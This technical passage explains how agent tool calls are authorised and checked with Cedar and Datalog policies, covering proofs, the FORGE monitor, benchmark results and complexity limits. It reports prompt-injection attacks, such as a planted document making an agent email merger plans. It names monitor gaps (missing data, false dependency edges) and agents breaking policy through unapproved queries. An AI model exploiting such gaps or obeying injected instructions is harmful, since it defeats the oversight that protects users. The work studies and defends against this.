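SMT-LIB, the common input format of SMT solvers, can express both decidable and undecidable problems. Cedar uses only a decidable part of it, namely formulas without quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") over Booleans, 64-bit integers, strings, finite sets and records. Each feature that Cedar omits would require formulas outside this part.

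Cedar has no general loops and no recursion, so each expression in a rule becomes one piece of the formula and the translation always ends. The translator could not determine how many copies of an unbounded loop's body to write. A rule can test whether a set contains a value or overlaps another set, but it cannot apply a custom condition to each element. Datalog, a rule language for databases, does allow rules that refer to themselves, and *Cedar* points out that the equivalence of two Datalog programs is undecidable.

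Cedar rules can only compare strings for equality or match them against a fixed pattern with `like`. They cannot join two strings, compare their lengths or use a backreference, so the open and undecidable string problems do not arise. This means a rule cannot build the path of a user's home folder from the user's name, but the policy author can usually give each file an owner attribute and write `resource.owner == principal` instead.

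Rules can add, subtract and compare Cedar's 64-bit integers, and multiply them by constants. Because there are finitely many 64-bit values, no arithmetic condition can encode Hilbert's tenth problem. A sum that exceeds 64 bits causes an evaluation error, which the translation also represents.

Wildcards keep the worst case expensive, as they do for Zelkova, so a solver can still run out of time.

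### Why a rule reaches only a bounded set of entities

A Cedar rule can look up an entity's data only by naming the entity or by following attributes from the request, each written out in the rule. For example, `resource.owner.manager` follows two attributes, but no rule can keep following `manager` until it reaches the chief executive. A rule can therefore look up at most as many entities as it has expressions, however many files the company has. *Cedar* calls these entities the rule's footprint. The footprint of `principal in resource.readers` consists of the principal, the resource and the resource's group of readers.

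The footprint makes it possible to describe the hierarchy without quantifiers. The translation represents membership as a function from each entity to the set of its ancestors, meaning everything that contains it directly or indirectly. The solver can choose any function that satisfies the formula, so without further constraints it could put team A in team B and B in A, although a valid hierarchy has no cycles. A general ban on cycles would need a quantifier ("for every team"), and quantified constraints of this kind make the encoding undecidable.

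Cedar's translation states the ban only for entities in the footprint. Writing anc(X) for the ancestors of X, it requires for the two teams that

- A ∉ anc(A) and B ∉ anc(B);
- if B ∈ anc(A), then anc(B) ⊆ anc(A), and the same with A and B exchanged.

If each team were in the other, then A ∈ anc(B) ⊆ anc(A), which contradicts the first line. The solver now correctly finds no solution.

A solution may still contain a cycle among entities that the rules never look up. Cedar's analysis repairs the solution by keeping the solver's choice of ancestors for entities in the footprint and removing the ancestors of all other entities. The rules still give the same results because they depend only on the footprint. The analysis then keeps only the finitely many entities that occur in the policy or the repaired solution. This produces a concrete request with its entity data, which the administrator can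 run through Cedar.

### One edit under two schemas

Suppose an administrator deletes the forbid rule from P, reasoning that only public files can go outside anyway. Call the result P'. To check whether P subsumes P', write E for "the address ends with @example.org", U for "the file is in the public folder" and K for "the file is in the confidential folder". P' permits a call when (E or U) holds. P permits it when (E or U) holds and (K and not E) does not. The calls that only P' permits are therefore those that satisfy

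U and K and not E.

This formula is satisfiable, because Cedar allows an entity to have several parents. In one witness, the confidential folder is inside the public one, and the agent emails salaries.csv to eve@example.net. The ancestor constraints hold, since the file is in both folders and neither folder contains itself. So P does not subsume P', and the forbid rule is not redundant.

Suppose the schema gives each file a string attribute `level`, and the rules test `resource.level == "public"` and `resource.level == "confidential"` instead of the file's folder. The same edit leads to the same formula, but U and K can no longer both be true because a file has only one level, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the deletion changes nothing.

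Completeness depends on the schema. Cedar's analysis considers every arrangement of entities that the schema allows, including folder layouts a company would never use, and a schema cannot declare that two particular folders never overlap. Changing the schema can also invalidate an earlier result. *Cedar* gives an example in which a developer replaces one rule that lists two actions with two rules that each use an equality test for one action. The two versions are equivalent until somebody adds a sub-action to one of the actions, because the list covers sub-actions and the equality tests do not.

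Amazon has released the translator and a command-line tool that compares policies in both directions. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the tool classifies a new policy as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application has one rule that lets users view their own photos and other people's public photos. A developer splits it into two permit rules and adds a forbid rule for private photos. The tool classifies the new policy as less permissive, because the forbid rule also locks owners out of their own private photos.

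### The theorems and their conditions

AWS has proved the analysis sound and complete in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In the case of subsumption, the theorems concern the formula for "P' permits the request and P does not":

- Soundness: if the formula is unsatisfiable, then P permits every request that P' permits, with any well-formed entity data that fits the schema.
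- Completeness: if the formula is satisfiable, then some request with well-formed entity data exists that P' permits and P denies.

Cedar's proof documentation defines "well-formed" by two conditions. First, every entity mentioned in the policy, the request or the data must itself be in the data, so that there are no dangling references. Second, the ancestor relation must be the transitive closure of an acyclic graph, which means that no entity is its own ancestor and that an ancestor of an entity's ancestor is also an ancestor of that entity.

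The proofs cover several checks, each with its own pair of theorems:

| Check | What it proves if no witness exists | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Never errors | A rule never fails during evaluation | A request on which it fails |
| Always allows | The policy permits every request | A request it denies |
| Always denies | The policy permits no request | A request it permits |
| Subsumption | P permits everything that P' permits | A request that only P' permits |
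| Equivalence | Both policies permit the same requests | A request on which they differ |
| Disjointness | No request satisfies both policies | A request that both permit |

Missing entities can cause a leak that these proofs do not cover. Suppose one rule permits all email and another forbids sending a file outside when its `level` is "confidential". If the application omits the file's data, Cedar cannot read `level`, so evaluating the forbid rule causes an error. Cedar ignores rules that cause errors, so the email goes out. The first condition excludes incomplete data because missing entities would otherwise create counterexamples to almost every useful property. An application that relies on the proofs therefore has to ensure that its data is complete at run time.

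### How AWS built and checked the analysis

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes the four-part framework behind these proofs. A compiler translates rules into formulas, an authorizer combines them according to default deny and forbid-overrides-permit, an enforcer adds the ancestor constraints, and an extractor turns solutions into witnesses. An earlier account of Cedar had only a pen-and-paper proof about the translation and no method for extracting well-formed witnesses, so it could not establish completeness for a whole analysis.

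The central theorem states that evaluating a rule on an input gives the same result as evaluating the rule's formula on that input. A direct proof, attempted for part of the language in another proof tool, reached about 8,000 lines and was hard to maintain. Torlak split the theorem into two simpler properties. Let e be a rule's expression, x an input with unknowns in it, and I an assignment of values to the unknowns. Then

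compile(e, x) under I = compile(e, x under I) = the result Cedar gives for e.

The first equality means that filling in the unknowns before compiling gives the same result as filling them in afterward. The second means that when the input is fully known, compiling produces Cedar's result. Given both equalities, the proof of the central theorem takes four lines. The proofs also exposed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and passed errors along.

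The framework took 158 person-hours of modelling and 505 of proof. Building five analyses on it took one working day in total. Torlak ran them on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish, using the solver cvc5 on an ordinary quad-core processor. In every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. Three of the eight contained possible mistakes, such as a rule that another rule made redundant.

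Each new language feature needs new proofs, which limits how fast Cedar can grow without losing its guarantees. Adding dates and durations to the analysis took 8 days for a developer who was new to Lean, and adding key-value tags on entities took 4. Enumerated entity types took a few minutes because existing proofs about actions covered nearly everything. Adding dates and durations to Cedar's formal definition took 26 days, longer than adding them to the analysis.

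The theorems assume that the solver is correct, and they apply to programs written in Lean. AWS's production service uses a version written in Rust, which AWS tests daily against the Lean version on random inputs. An error in the Rust version could therefore go unnoticed until a test triggers it.

### Cedar at an agent's gateway

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the Amazon service that checks an agent's tool calls at a gateway, uses Cedar both to decide whether to allow each call and to analyze the policies. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026), a generator builds the Cedar schema from the tools' descriptions in the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools. Each tool becomes an action, and its arguments become fields of the context. Facts about the user, such as a customer's tier, come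 from a signed login token that the model cannot alter, and a rule can combine these facts with arguments generated by the model.

The gateway also filters the list of tools that the agent sees. Cedar can evaluate a policy when part of the request is unknown. If the policy would deny a tool regardless of the unknown part, the gateway leaves that tool and its description off the list.

When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, Cedar's analysis examines them together and rejects the operation if it finds certain logical errors, such as a refund rule that can never apply because it requires a customer's tier to equal both "Gold" and "Platinum". The comparison tool can find subtler changes. For example, one policy allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An administrator adds "and the quantity is over 200" to the exception.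 The added condition makes the policy more permissive because the exception now applies to fewer orders, so an order for 73 limited-edition items gets the discount.

### Requirements about earlier calls

Cedar decides each request separately and keeps no record of it. By itself, it therefore cannot express rules such as "an approval must come before a transfer" or "the office agent may not email anyone outside after reading salaries.csv". Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) describe this as a limit on using Cedar for agents whose tasks depend on the order of actions, in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*.

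Their own policy for a medical-records agent works around it. A program outside Cedar reads the session's history and adds the relevant facts to each request. One Boolean records whether the agent is about to write to the record of a patient it has never looked up, and another records whether the user has confirmed the change. The Cedar rules only read these values. The office agent could have a similar Boolean, `read_confidential`, and a forbid rule could block outside email whenever it is true.

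The solver can prove that no email leaves the company while `read_confidential` is true, but it treats that Boolean as an unknown. The proof doesn't establish that reading salaries.csv sets the Boolean, or that the program that sets it still tracks the data after the agent copies the file to notes.txt. Someone has to verify that program separately. FORGE, which uses Datalog, lets the policy's own rules refer to the history.

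Passing history in this way can also fail when the history is missing. In the medical policy, the rule that requires confirmation before a write applies only if the request includes session data. The policy's first rule permits everything that no forbid rule blocks, so a write request without session data goes ahead unconfirmed unless another rule blocks it. An administrator could find this case by checking the policy against the requirement that every permitted write has a confirmation, because a request without session data would be a counterexample.

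### Rules that a language model translates from instructions

Companies usually write their rules for agents in ordinary language, and several systems use a language model to translate them into policies. The methods for checking a translated policy differ mainly in what they compare it with.

The simplest checks use no description of the intended policy. AgentCore can generate Cedar policies from an English description, and AWS uses automated reasoning to look for policies that are too permissive, are too restrictive, or contain impossible conditions. AWS reports, without giving figures, that this feedback makes the generated policies much more accurate. These checks catch a rule that can never apply, but they miss a wrong spending limit because it doesn't make the rule inconsistent.

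Mondl and colleagues add a second language model that judges whether each policy matches the original instructions. They started with an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. Some further rules came from those researchers' software instead of the written policy. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks with electronic medical records, and counted how many the Cedar policy would have blocked.

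The policy blocked all 99 adversarial runs in which the agent tried to change a record. It also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs with such an attempt. Many of those blocks may be correct, since the written policy requires a confirmation before every change. But a policy that banned all changes would have had a slightly higher block rate, so the rate is weak evidence that the translation is right. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy the rules enforce, but not whether an agent could still do its job.

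*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines what goes wrong when written policies are translated into rules. A language model extracts candidate rules from a written policy, each of which forbids or requires a condition from a fixed list for certain tools. The compiler, which does not use Cedar, then checks each candidate with simple operations on sets of names, without a solver. It needs only the tools' descriptions and two tables, which record what arguments each condition reads and which tools can make it true or false.

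These checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for an airline's policy and 7 of 53 for a retailer's, though the candidates include repeats because the model extracted the rules five times. The airline defects were:

- 11 rules that applied to every tool and that the compiler could not narrow down;
- 8 that read an argument which the tool does not have;
- 5 with a condition that no available tool could ever satisfy;
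- 5 that demanded the user's confirmation for merely looking something up.

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that look up a user's identity. Those two tools are the only means of authentication, so the rule caused a deadlock. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting them.

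Cedar's "always denies" check would miss this deadlock if someone wrote the rule in Cedar with a Boolean `authenticated` in the context. The solver would set `authenticated` to true and find many permitted calls. The defect is a reachability problem, because no sequence of permitted calls ever makes `authenticated` true. The table of tools in NOMOS has just enough information about what each tool does to detect the one-rule case. Yu and colleagues note that two rules can still deadlock if each blocks the tool the other needs.

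Structural checks cannot find a rule that works properly but has the wrong meaning. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This method finds rules that block too much if successful runs have been recorded, but it would not reveal a rule that permits too much.

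### AutoCedar: agreeing on the target first

AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa and colleagues, fixes a formal target before a language model writes the policy. In their running example, a musician shares an album through an app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The system proceeds in four steps:

1. A model proposes a schema, and a reviewer approves or rejects each declaration.
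2. The model sorts the sentences into alternative ways of getting permission (being in the band, being the producer) and restrictions that apply to all of them (the embargo). It writes a short Cedar condition for each sentence, and the reviewer approves or rejects a plain-English version of the condition, shown next to the original sentence.
3. The program combines the approved conditions. Each way of getting permission, together with the restrictions, becomes a floor, which the policy must permit in full. If the instructions list every way, the union of the floors is also the ceiling.
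4. The model writes the policy, and Cedar's analysis checks it against every floor and ceiling. After a failure, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy and receives a witness where one exists.

To demonstrate the last step, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The analysis returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, along with an instruction to tighten the policy. The model cannot change the target to make its policy pass.

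Given ready-made targets, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in the team's benchmark. A comparison on 100 of the tasks separates the effects of the target and the feedback. With one attempt and without the target, the model passed 85 tasks. Showing it the target barely changed the number of passes, to 84, but cut the average number of failed checks from 15.58 to 0.27. With repeated attempts and the solver's unprocessed feedback, the model passed 94, and the full system passed all 100.

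In the test against 200 reference policies, AutoCedar finished 197 policies, and all of them satisfied their own targets, but 19 were still wrong. In 16 cases, a floor required the policy to permit requests that the reference policy denied. In two, a ceiling excluded requests that the reference policy permitted, and in one, both happened. The policy writer and the solver had worked correctly in all 19 cases, and the error was in the approved target.

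The checks also miss any rule the model adds that permits an action not mentioned in the instructions, because the system builds floors and ceilings only for actions that are mentioned.

### Why complete analysis cannot establish what the author meant

A complete analysis compares one formal text with another. It can prove that a policy permits nothing that its ceiling forbids, but someone also wrote the ceiling, and it may contain the same mistake as the policy.

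The sentence "Band members may download any track" can be read in two ways. It could let any user whose role is "band member" download the tracks on an album, whichever band that user plays in, or it could let only members of the band that made the album download them. Vatsa and colleagues point out that if the reviewer approves a schema with a simple role attribute, no later check can detect that the first reading is wrong.

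Suppose two authors write that sentence, each intending a different one of the two readings, and both receive the same schema, policy and target. Any program given only these texts must return the same result for both authors. The policy is right for one and wrong for the other, so the program cannot be correct in both cases. A faster solver or a stronger completeness theorem would not help, because the input does not show which reading the author intended. Adding the original sentence to the input would not help either, since both authors wrote the same one.

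The author has to supply more information, and the analysis can make this easier. A person who would struggle to judge a page of rules can usually say whether the drummer of another band should be able to download this album. A program can generate such questions by comparing two independently written translations and showing the author a request that one allows and the other denies. At least one translation is wrong about that request. Even if the translations are equivalent, they may share a misreading, which is more likely when the same model wrote both.

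## Datalog policies: easy to evaluate, undecidable to compare

A Cedar rule can test whether a file is in a folder at any depth, but it can follow a chain of attributes, such as a file's owner and that owner's manager, only for as many steps as its author wrote out. It also has no access to earlier calls unless another program supplies a record of them. Datalog, a rule language from database theory, removes both limits. Its rules may refer to themselves, so they can follow chains of any length, including the chain of events that led an agent to propose a call. A monitor can still evaluate such a policy quickly, but no program can determine, for every pair of Datalog policies, whether one permits more than the other.

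Datalog policies predate AI agents. *Policy Description Language for Authorization Using Logic-Based Programming* (Hashimoto, Tsuii and colleagues, 2026), a translation of a 2010 paper, expresses policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, in a language built on Datalog. Even the simplified default SELinux policy has nearly 40,000 lines of rules. The Datalog-based language lets attributes inherit permissions from other attributes, so administrators have less to write.

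### Facts, rules and recursion

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor for agents that they first circulated under the name PCAS. It takes its policies in Datalog. One of them blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted and secret input. Suppose the office agent reads a vendor's document, reads salaries.csv, and then proposes an email to eve@example.net. The monitor records these facts:

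```
UntrustedInput(doc)       SensitiveInput(salaries)
DependsOn(message, doc)   DependsOn(message, salaries)
DependsOn(mail, message)  ExternalSend(mail)
```

Here `message` is the model's message proposing the email and `mail` is the call itself. In simplified form, the policy has five rules:

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
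HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". A rule's head is the part before the sign, and its body is the part after. The second and fourth rules are recursive, because the relation in the head also occurs in the body. Evaluation applies all the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. The first round derives Tainted(doc) and HasSecret(salaries). The second round passes both labels to `message`, the third passes them to `mail`, and the fourth derives Deny(mail). None of these rules contains a file name, so renaming the file after reading it would not prevent the denial.

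Rules may also contain "not". FORGE's policy for a coding agent blocks it from publishing code until a security scan has covered every recent edit:

```
Uncovered(e) :- Edit(e), not Covered(e).
Deny(a)      :- Push(a), Uncovered(e).
```

Other rules derive Covered(e) when a passing scan depends on the edit e. The condition `not Covered(e)` holds when no rule derives Covered(e), so the program must finish computing Covered before it checks the condition. Negation is stratified when the rules can be put in layers so that every relation is complete before a later layer negates it. This excludes circular rules such as "a tool is trusted if it is not trusted".

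Answer set programming, a related rule language, does allow circular negation. A set of rules may then have several consistent outcomes or none, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even when the rules are fixed. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses this language to authorise agents' tools. Its rules classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, but so did a hand-written program and a language model given the same facts, so the test does not show that the more expressive language helps.

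### Why evaluation always halts

The textbook chapter *Datalog* requires every variable in a rule's head to occur in its body too, so every derived fact contains only values that were already in the data or the rules. If there are n such values, a relation with k columns can hold at most nᵏ facts. Evaluation applies the rules repeatedly until they add no new facts, so it must stop because the number of possible facts is finite.

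The same count bounds the running time. A rule with v variables has at most nᵛ substitutions to try in each round, and k and v are constants when the rules are fixed. For a session with 1,000 events, the five rules above can derive at most 3,000 facts. Stratified negation does not change the argument, because the layers run one after another. Without negation, Datalog evaluation is P-complete in the size of the data and EXPTIME-complete when the rules also count as input (Krötzsch 2025, *Database Theory*). In FORGE, the monitor's median decision time was 0.19 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once.

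Evaluation may run forever once rules can build new values, for example by joining strings. *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable* (Shmueli, 1993) proves that with such rules it is undecidable whether a query has any answer, even on one given database. The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of strings, the task is to find a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, whose first strings, joined in order, give the same result as their second strings. Rules that append strings can search for such a sequence, but nothing bounds its length.

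### FORGE during a run

FORGE keeps a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge records that a later event may depend on an earlier one. FORGE treats a message from the model as depending on every message in the model's input, since nobody can tell which ones influenced it. When an agent proposes a call, the monitor waits until the graph contains everything the call depends on and then evaluates the policy. If the policy derives Deny, the monitor blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent.

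The guarantee that no forbidden call runs assumes that every relevant call passes through the monitor and that the recorded facts accurately describe events, dependencies and identities. Palumbo and colleagues regard extra dependency edges as harmless because they can only cause more calls to be blocked. This is true of the email policy, but not of rules that permit a call because a dependency exists. In the coding policy, a false edge from a scan to an edit would mark an unscanned edit as covered, and the agent could then publish it.

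Palumbo and colleagues compared two FORGE policies using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. The first, taken from FIDES, forbids consequential calls once the agent has seen untrusted content and restricts where confidential data may go. The second, the provenance policy, checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its destination came from the user or another trusted source. All four configurations below also repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results, a defence built into AgentDojo.

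| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Model selects the allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

AgentDojo counts some blocked attempts as successful attacks. Without those, the attack success rates for the two FORGE policies are 0.3% and 0.2%. In all the remaining successful attacks, the agent promoted the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which requires no tool call. The provenance policy preserves far more legitimate work than the FIDES policy at about the same level of security. The simple tool filter preserves even more but lets more attacks through.

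The provenance policy also shows how hard such rules are to get right. A user may ask the agent to delete the largest file without naming it. One rule authorises the agent to delete a file if some listing returned by a tool shows that it is the largest. But after the deletion, a new listing would show the next file as the largest, so the agent could delete that one too. A second rule therefore blocks the deletion if any listing shows a different file as the largest.

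On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agents had the written company policy in their instructions both with and without FORGE. Averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained most on the airline tasks, while Gemini's success rate fell slightly. The benefit seems to come from the explanations that accompany a refusal. In airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one call, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, and in the rest it was 84.8% with and without FORGE. But the LEANGUARD monitor lowered success on the same benchmark with Qwen models, even when its refusals included explanations.

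Task success is a poor measure of compliance. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent violated the policy by looking up products before authenticating the customer, yet 13 of those trials received full marks.

Two smaller experiments counted violations directly. MALADE is a group of agents that assess drug side effects, and its policy requires a supervisor's approval before an agent queries a US government database. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries. With FORGE they made none, but the mean time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. In the other experiment, a planted document contained instructions for a GPT-4.1-mini agent to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a prompt against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials, and with FORGE it never sent them.

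Palumbo and colleagues also had a language model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog five times. On three held-out tasks, two translations did as well as the hand-written policy, succeeding in all 15 trials, but the worst succeeded in only 10. It required every cancellation to meet a condition that was only one of the ways to qualify. The recorded conversations used for checking contained no cancellation that should have been allowed, so a rule blocking every cancellation would have passed. Comparing the translation with a trusted policy could have produced a valid cancellation that the translation blocked.

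### Comparing two rules without recursion

A conjunctive query is a single rule without recursion, negation or comparisons. Suppose an old policy lets members of the team that owns a file read it, and the new policy also requires clearance:

```
old:  MayRead(x, y) :- Owns(s, y), Member(x, s).
new:  MayRead(u, f) :- Owns(t, f), Member(u, t), Cleared(u).
```

The old query contains the new one if, on every database, each answer to the new query is also an answer to the old one. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved in 1977 that this holds exactly when there is a homomorphism from the old query to the new one. A homomorphism replaces the old query's variables with terms of the new one so that the heads match and every condition in the old body becomes a condition in the new body. Here x becomes u, y becomes f and s becomes t. The two old conditions become Owns(t, f) and Member(u, t), both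 of which are in the new rule, so the new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't.

No homomorphism exists in the other direction, because Cleared(u) has nothing to map to. The failed test also supplies a witness. Replacing the variables in the old rule's body with constants gives a database of two facts, such as Owns(sales, plan) and Member(alice, sales). On this database, the old policy lets Alice read the plan and the new one does not.

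The test is also complete, which follows from the same small database made from the new rule's body. If the old query contains the new one, it must return the right answer on that database, and the substitution that produces this answer is a homomorphism. Conversely, if a homomorphism exists, any values that satisfy the new rule also satisfy the old one once its variables are replaced according to the homomorphism.

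A homomorphism may merge variables. For example, adding the conditions Owns(r, y) and Member(w, r) to the old rule changes nothing, because r can become s and w can become x. Deciding whether suitable replacements exist is NP-complete. It is hard because it includes three-colouring, a well-known NP-complete problem. Let one query's conditions be the edges of a graph and the other's be all pairs of different colours from a set of three. A homomorphism from the first to the second is then a colouring of the graph in which neighbours have different colours. Access rules usually have only a few conditions, so the search is short in practice.

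### What more expressive rules cost

The table lists the complexity of deciding whether an old query contains a new one, for increasingly expressive rules. EXPSPACE problems need at most exponential memory. The time bound for 2EXPTIME is 2 raised to an exponential function of the input length, and the bound for 3EXPTIME has one more exponential.

| New query | Old query | Does the old contain the new? |
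|---|---|---|
| One conjunctive query, or a union of several | the same | NP-complete |
| Unions with <, ≠ or "not" on recorded facts | the same | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Non-recursive rules that use one another | the same | coNEXPTIME-complete |
| Path queries | the same | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Recursive rules | a union of conjunctive queries | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Recursive rules | non-recursive rules | 3EXPTIME-complete |
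| Monadic Datalog | the same | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Non-recursive rules with unrestricted "not" | the same | undecidable |
| Recursive rules | the same | undecidable |

**Unions.** Several permit rules form a union of queries. Yehoshua Sagiv and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1980 that an old union contains a new one exactly when each new query is contained in a single old query. Forbid rules add little difficulty. Let A and D be the calls that the old policy's permit and forbid rules match, and A' and D' the same for the new policy. The old policy subsumes the new one exactly when

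A' ⊆ A ∪ D' and A' ∩ D ⊆ D'.

The first condition ensures that every call matched by a new permit rule was permitted before or is now forbidden. The second ensures that every call matched by both a new permit rule and an old forbid rule is still forbidden. Both are ordinary containment problems, because unions and intersections of such queries are again unions of conjunctive queries.

**Comparisons.** When rules use < and ≤, a single homomorphism may no longer be enough to prove containment. Suppose the new rule permits a call if someone moved a meeting from day i to day j and someone moved one from day j to day i. The old rule permits it if someone moved a meeting from day x to day y with x ≤ y. The old rule permits every call the new one does, because either i ≤ j or j ≤ i, but the two cases need different homomorphisms. Anthony Klug's method checks every possible ordering of the variables.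 Ron van der Meyden proved a matching lower bound, so the problem is among the hardest in Π₂ᵖ. This class lies between coNP and PSPACE and covers questions of the form "for every ordering, is there a homomorphism?"

**Non-recursive rules that use one another** can describe very long conditions briefly. If each of 30 rules joins two copies of the path described by the previous rule, the last rule describes a path of about a billion steps. Comparing policies written this way is therefore coNEXPTIME-complete, a bound that *Stream Reasoning in Temporal Datalog* (2017) takes from work by Michael Benedikt and Georg Gottlob.

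A **path query** follows links whose labels match a regular expression. For nested groups, `member part_of* owns` leads from a user to a group, up through any number of enclosing groups, and on to the files those groups own. Comparing two single paths means comparing their regular expressions, which is PSPACE-complete and can be done with the automata used for file-name patterns. Diego Calvanese, Giuseppe De Giacomo, Maurizio Lenzerini and Moshe Vardi proved that the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete when a rule combines several paths, which may also follow links backwards.

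**Recursive rules under a non-recursive limit.** Suppose a recursive policy lets employees pass on read access to other employees:

```
MayRead(u, f) :- Owner(u, f), Employee(u).
MayRead(v, f) :- MayRead(u, f), Shares(u, v), Employee(v).
```

A requirement that only employees may read owned files is a single non-recursive rule. Surajit Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi proved that a program can always check whether a recursive policy stays within such a limit. Unfolding the recursion gives infinitely many conjunctive queries, one for each length of the sharing chain, but a finite automaton on trees can process them all. *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments* (2014) gives the complexity as 2EXPTIME when the limit is a union of conjunctive queries and 3EXPTIME when some of its rules build on others. If only the old policy is recursive, the check is much simpler. The program turns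 each new rule's body into a small database and runs the old policy on it.

In **monadic Datalog**, every derived relation has one column. FORGE's email policy qualifies, since Tainted, HasSecret and Deny each describe a single event, and DependsOn is recorded data. A program can therefore compare two versions of that policy, even though both are recursive. In *Monadic Datalog Containment* (2012), Benedikt, Bourhis and Senellart proved a 2EXPTIME lower bound for such comparisons, even when the old query is just a union of conjunctive queries. *First Order-Rewritability and Containment of Conjunctive Queries in Horn Description Logics* (2020), a study of logics for class hierarchies, extends the bound to a single conjunctive query and tree-shaped rule bodies. *Monadic Datalog Containment on Trees* (2014) shows that exponential time is enough when the data forms a tree, as folders do when each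 has one parent, and the rules refer only to the parent-child relation.

### Why full recursion makes comparison undecidable

Shmueli's proof translates grammars into Datalog. A context-free grammar generates strings by replacing symbols, and no program can decide for every two such grammars whether the second generates every string that the first does. Take a grammar that replaces S with "open S close" or with "open close". It generates some number of opens followed by the same number of closes. In the version of the proof given in *Datalog*, each replacement becomes a rule:

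```
S(x, y) :- Step(x, "open", u), S(u, v), Step(v, "close", y).
S(x, y) :- Step(x, "open", u), Step(u, "close", y).
```

The rules derive S(x, y) exactly when the recorded steps contain a path from x to y whose labels form a string that the grammar generates. A policy might use such rules to let an agent export data only after it has closed everything it opened.

Two grammars, G' and G, can be translated into a new and an old query, respectively. If G generates every string that G' does, the old query finds every answer of the new one, because the labels on any path that satisfies the new query form a string that G also generates. If G' generates some string that G does not, the new query finds an answer that the old one misses in a database consisting of one path labeled with that string. The old query therefore contains the new one exactly when G generates all the strings of G'. A program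 that decided containment would also decide whether one grammar generates all the strings of another, which is impossible.

Shmueli also shows, crediting Haim Gaifman, that in a rule whose body is S'(x, y), S(x, y), the second condition is redundant exactly when the old query S contains the new query S'. Since containment is undecidable, it is also undecidable whether deleting one condition from a recursive policy changes its decisions.

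Checking whether a rule can ever apply is easier. If the policy has no negation, constants or comparisons, every derivation still works when all the values in a database are replaced with a single value a. It is therefore enough to evaluate the policy on the database in which each recorded relation contains only a. Shmueli extends the test to rules with constants.

### Negation without recursion

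Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can determine whether an arbitrary formula of first-order logic is true in some finite structure. A finite database is a finite structure, and non-recursive rules with stratified negation can express any first-order formula. For example, they can express "every edit has a scan" as "there is no edit without a scan".

The proof records a computation as a table of facts, each giving the symbol in one cell of a Turing machine's memory at one step. Non-recursive rules derive Error if a cell is empty, holds two symbols or changes in a way the machine's instructions do not allow. A final rule permits a call if the table ends in a halting state and there is no Error. Some finite database satisfies this rule exactly when the machine halts. So it is undecidable whether the policy ever permits anything, and whether a policy that permits nothing subsumes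 it. Lecture slides from UMONS (2026) state the general result that containment, equivalence and satisfiability are all undecidable for relational calculus, a query language based on first-order logic.

Cedar policies can use "not" and remain decidable because a Cedar rule looks up only a bounded set of entities, so it cannot search the whole database for an exception. For Datalog, *Static analysis in datalog extensions* (Halevy, 2001) showed that it is decidable whether a recursive query ever has an answer if "not" applies only to recorded facts. FORGE's coding policy does not meet this condition because it applies "not" to Covered, which is a derived relation.

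### Uniform containment as a cautious test

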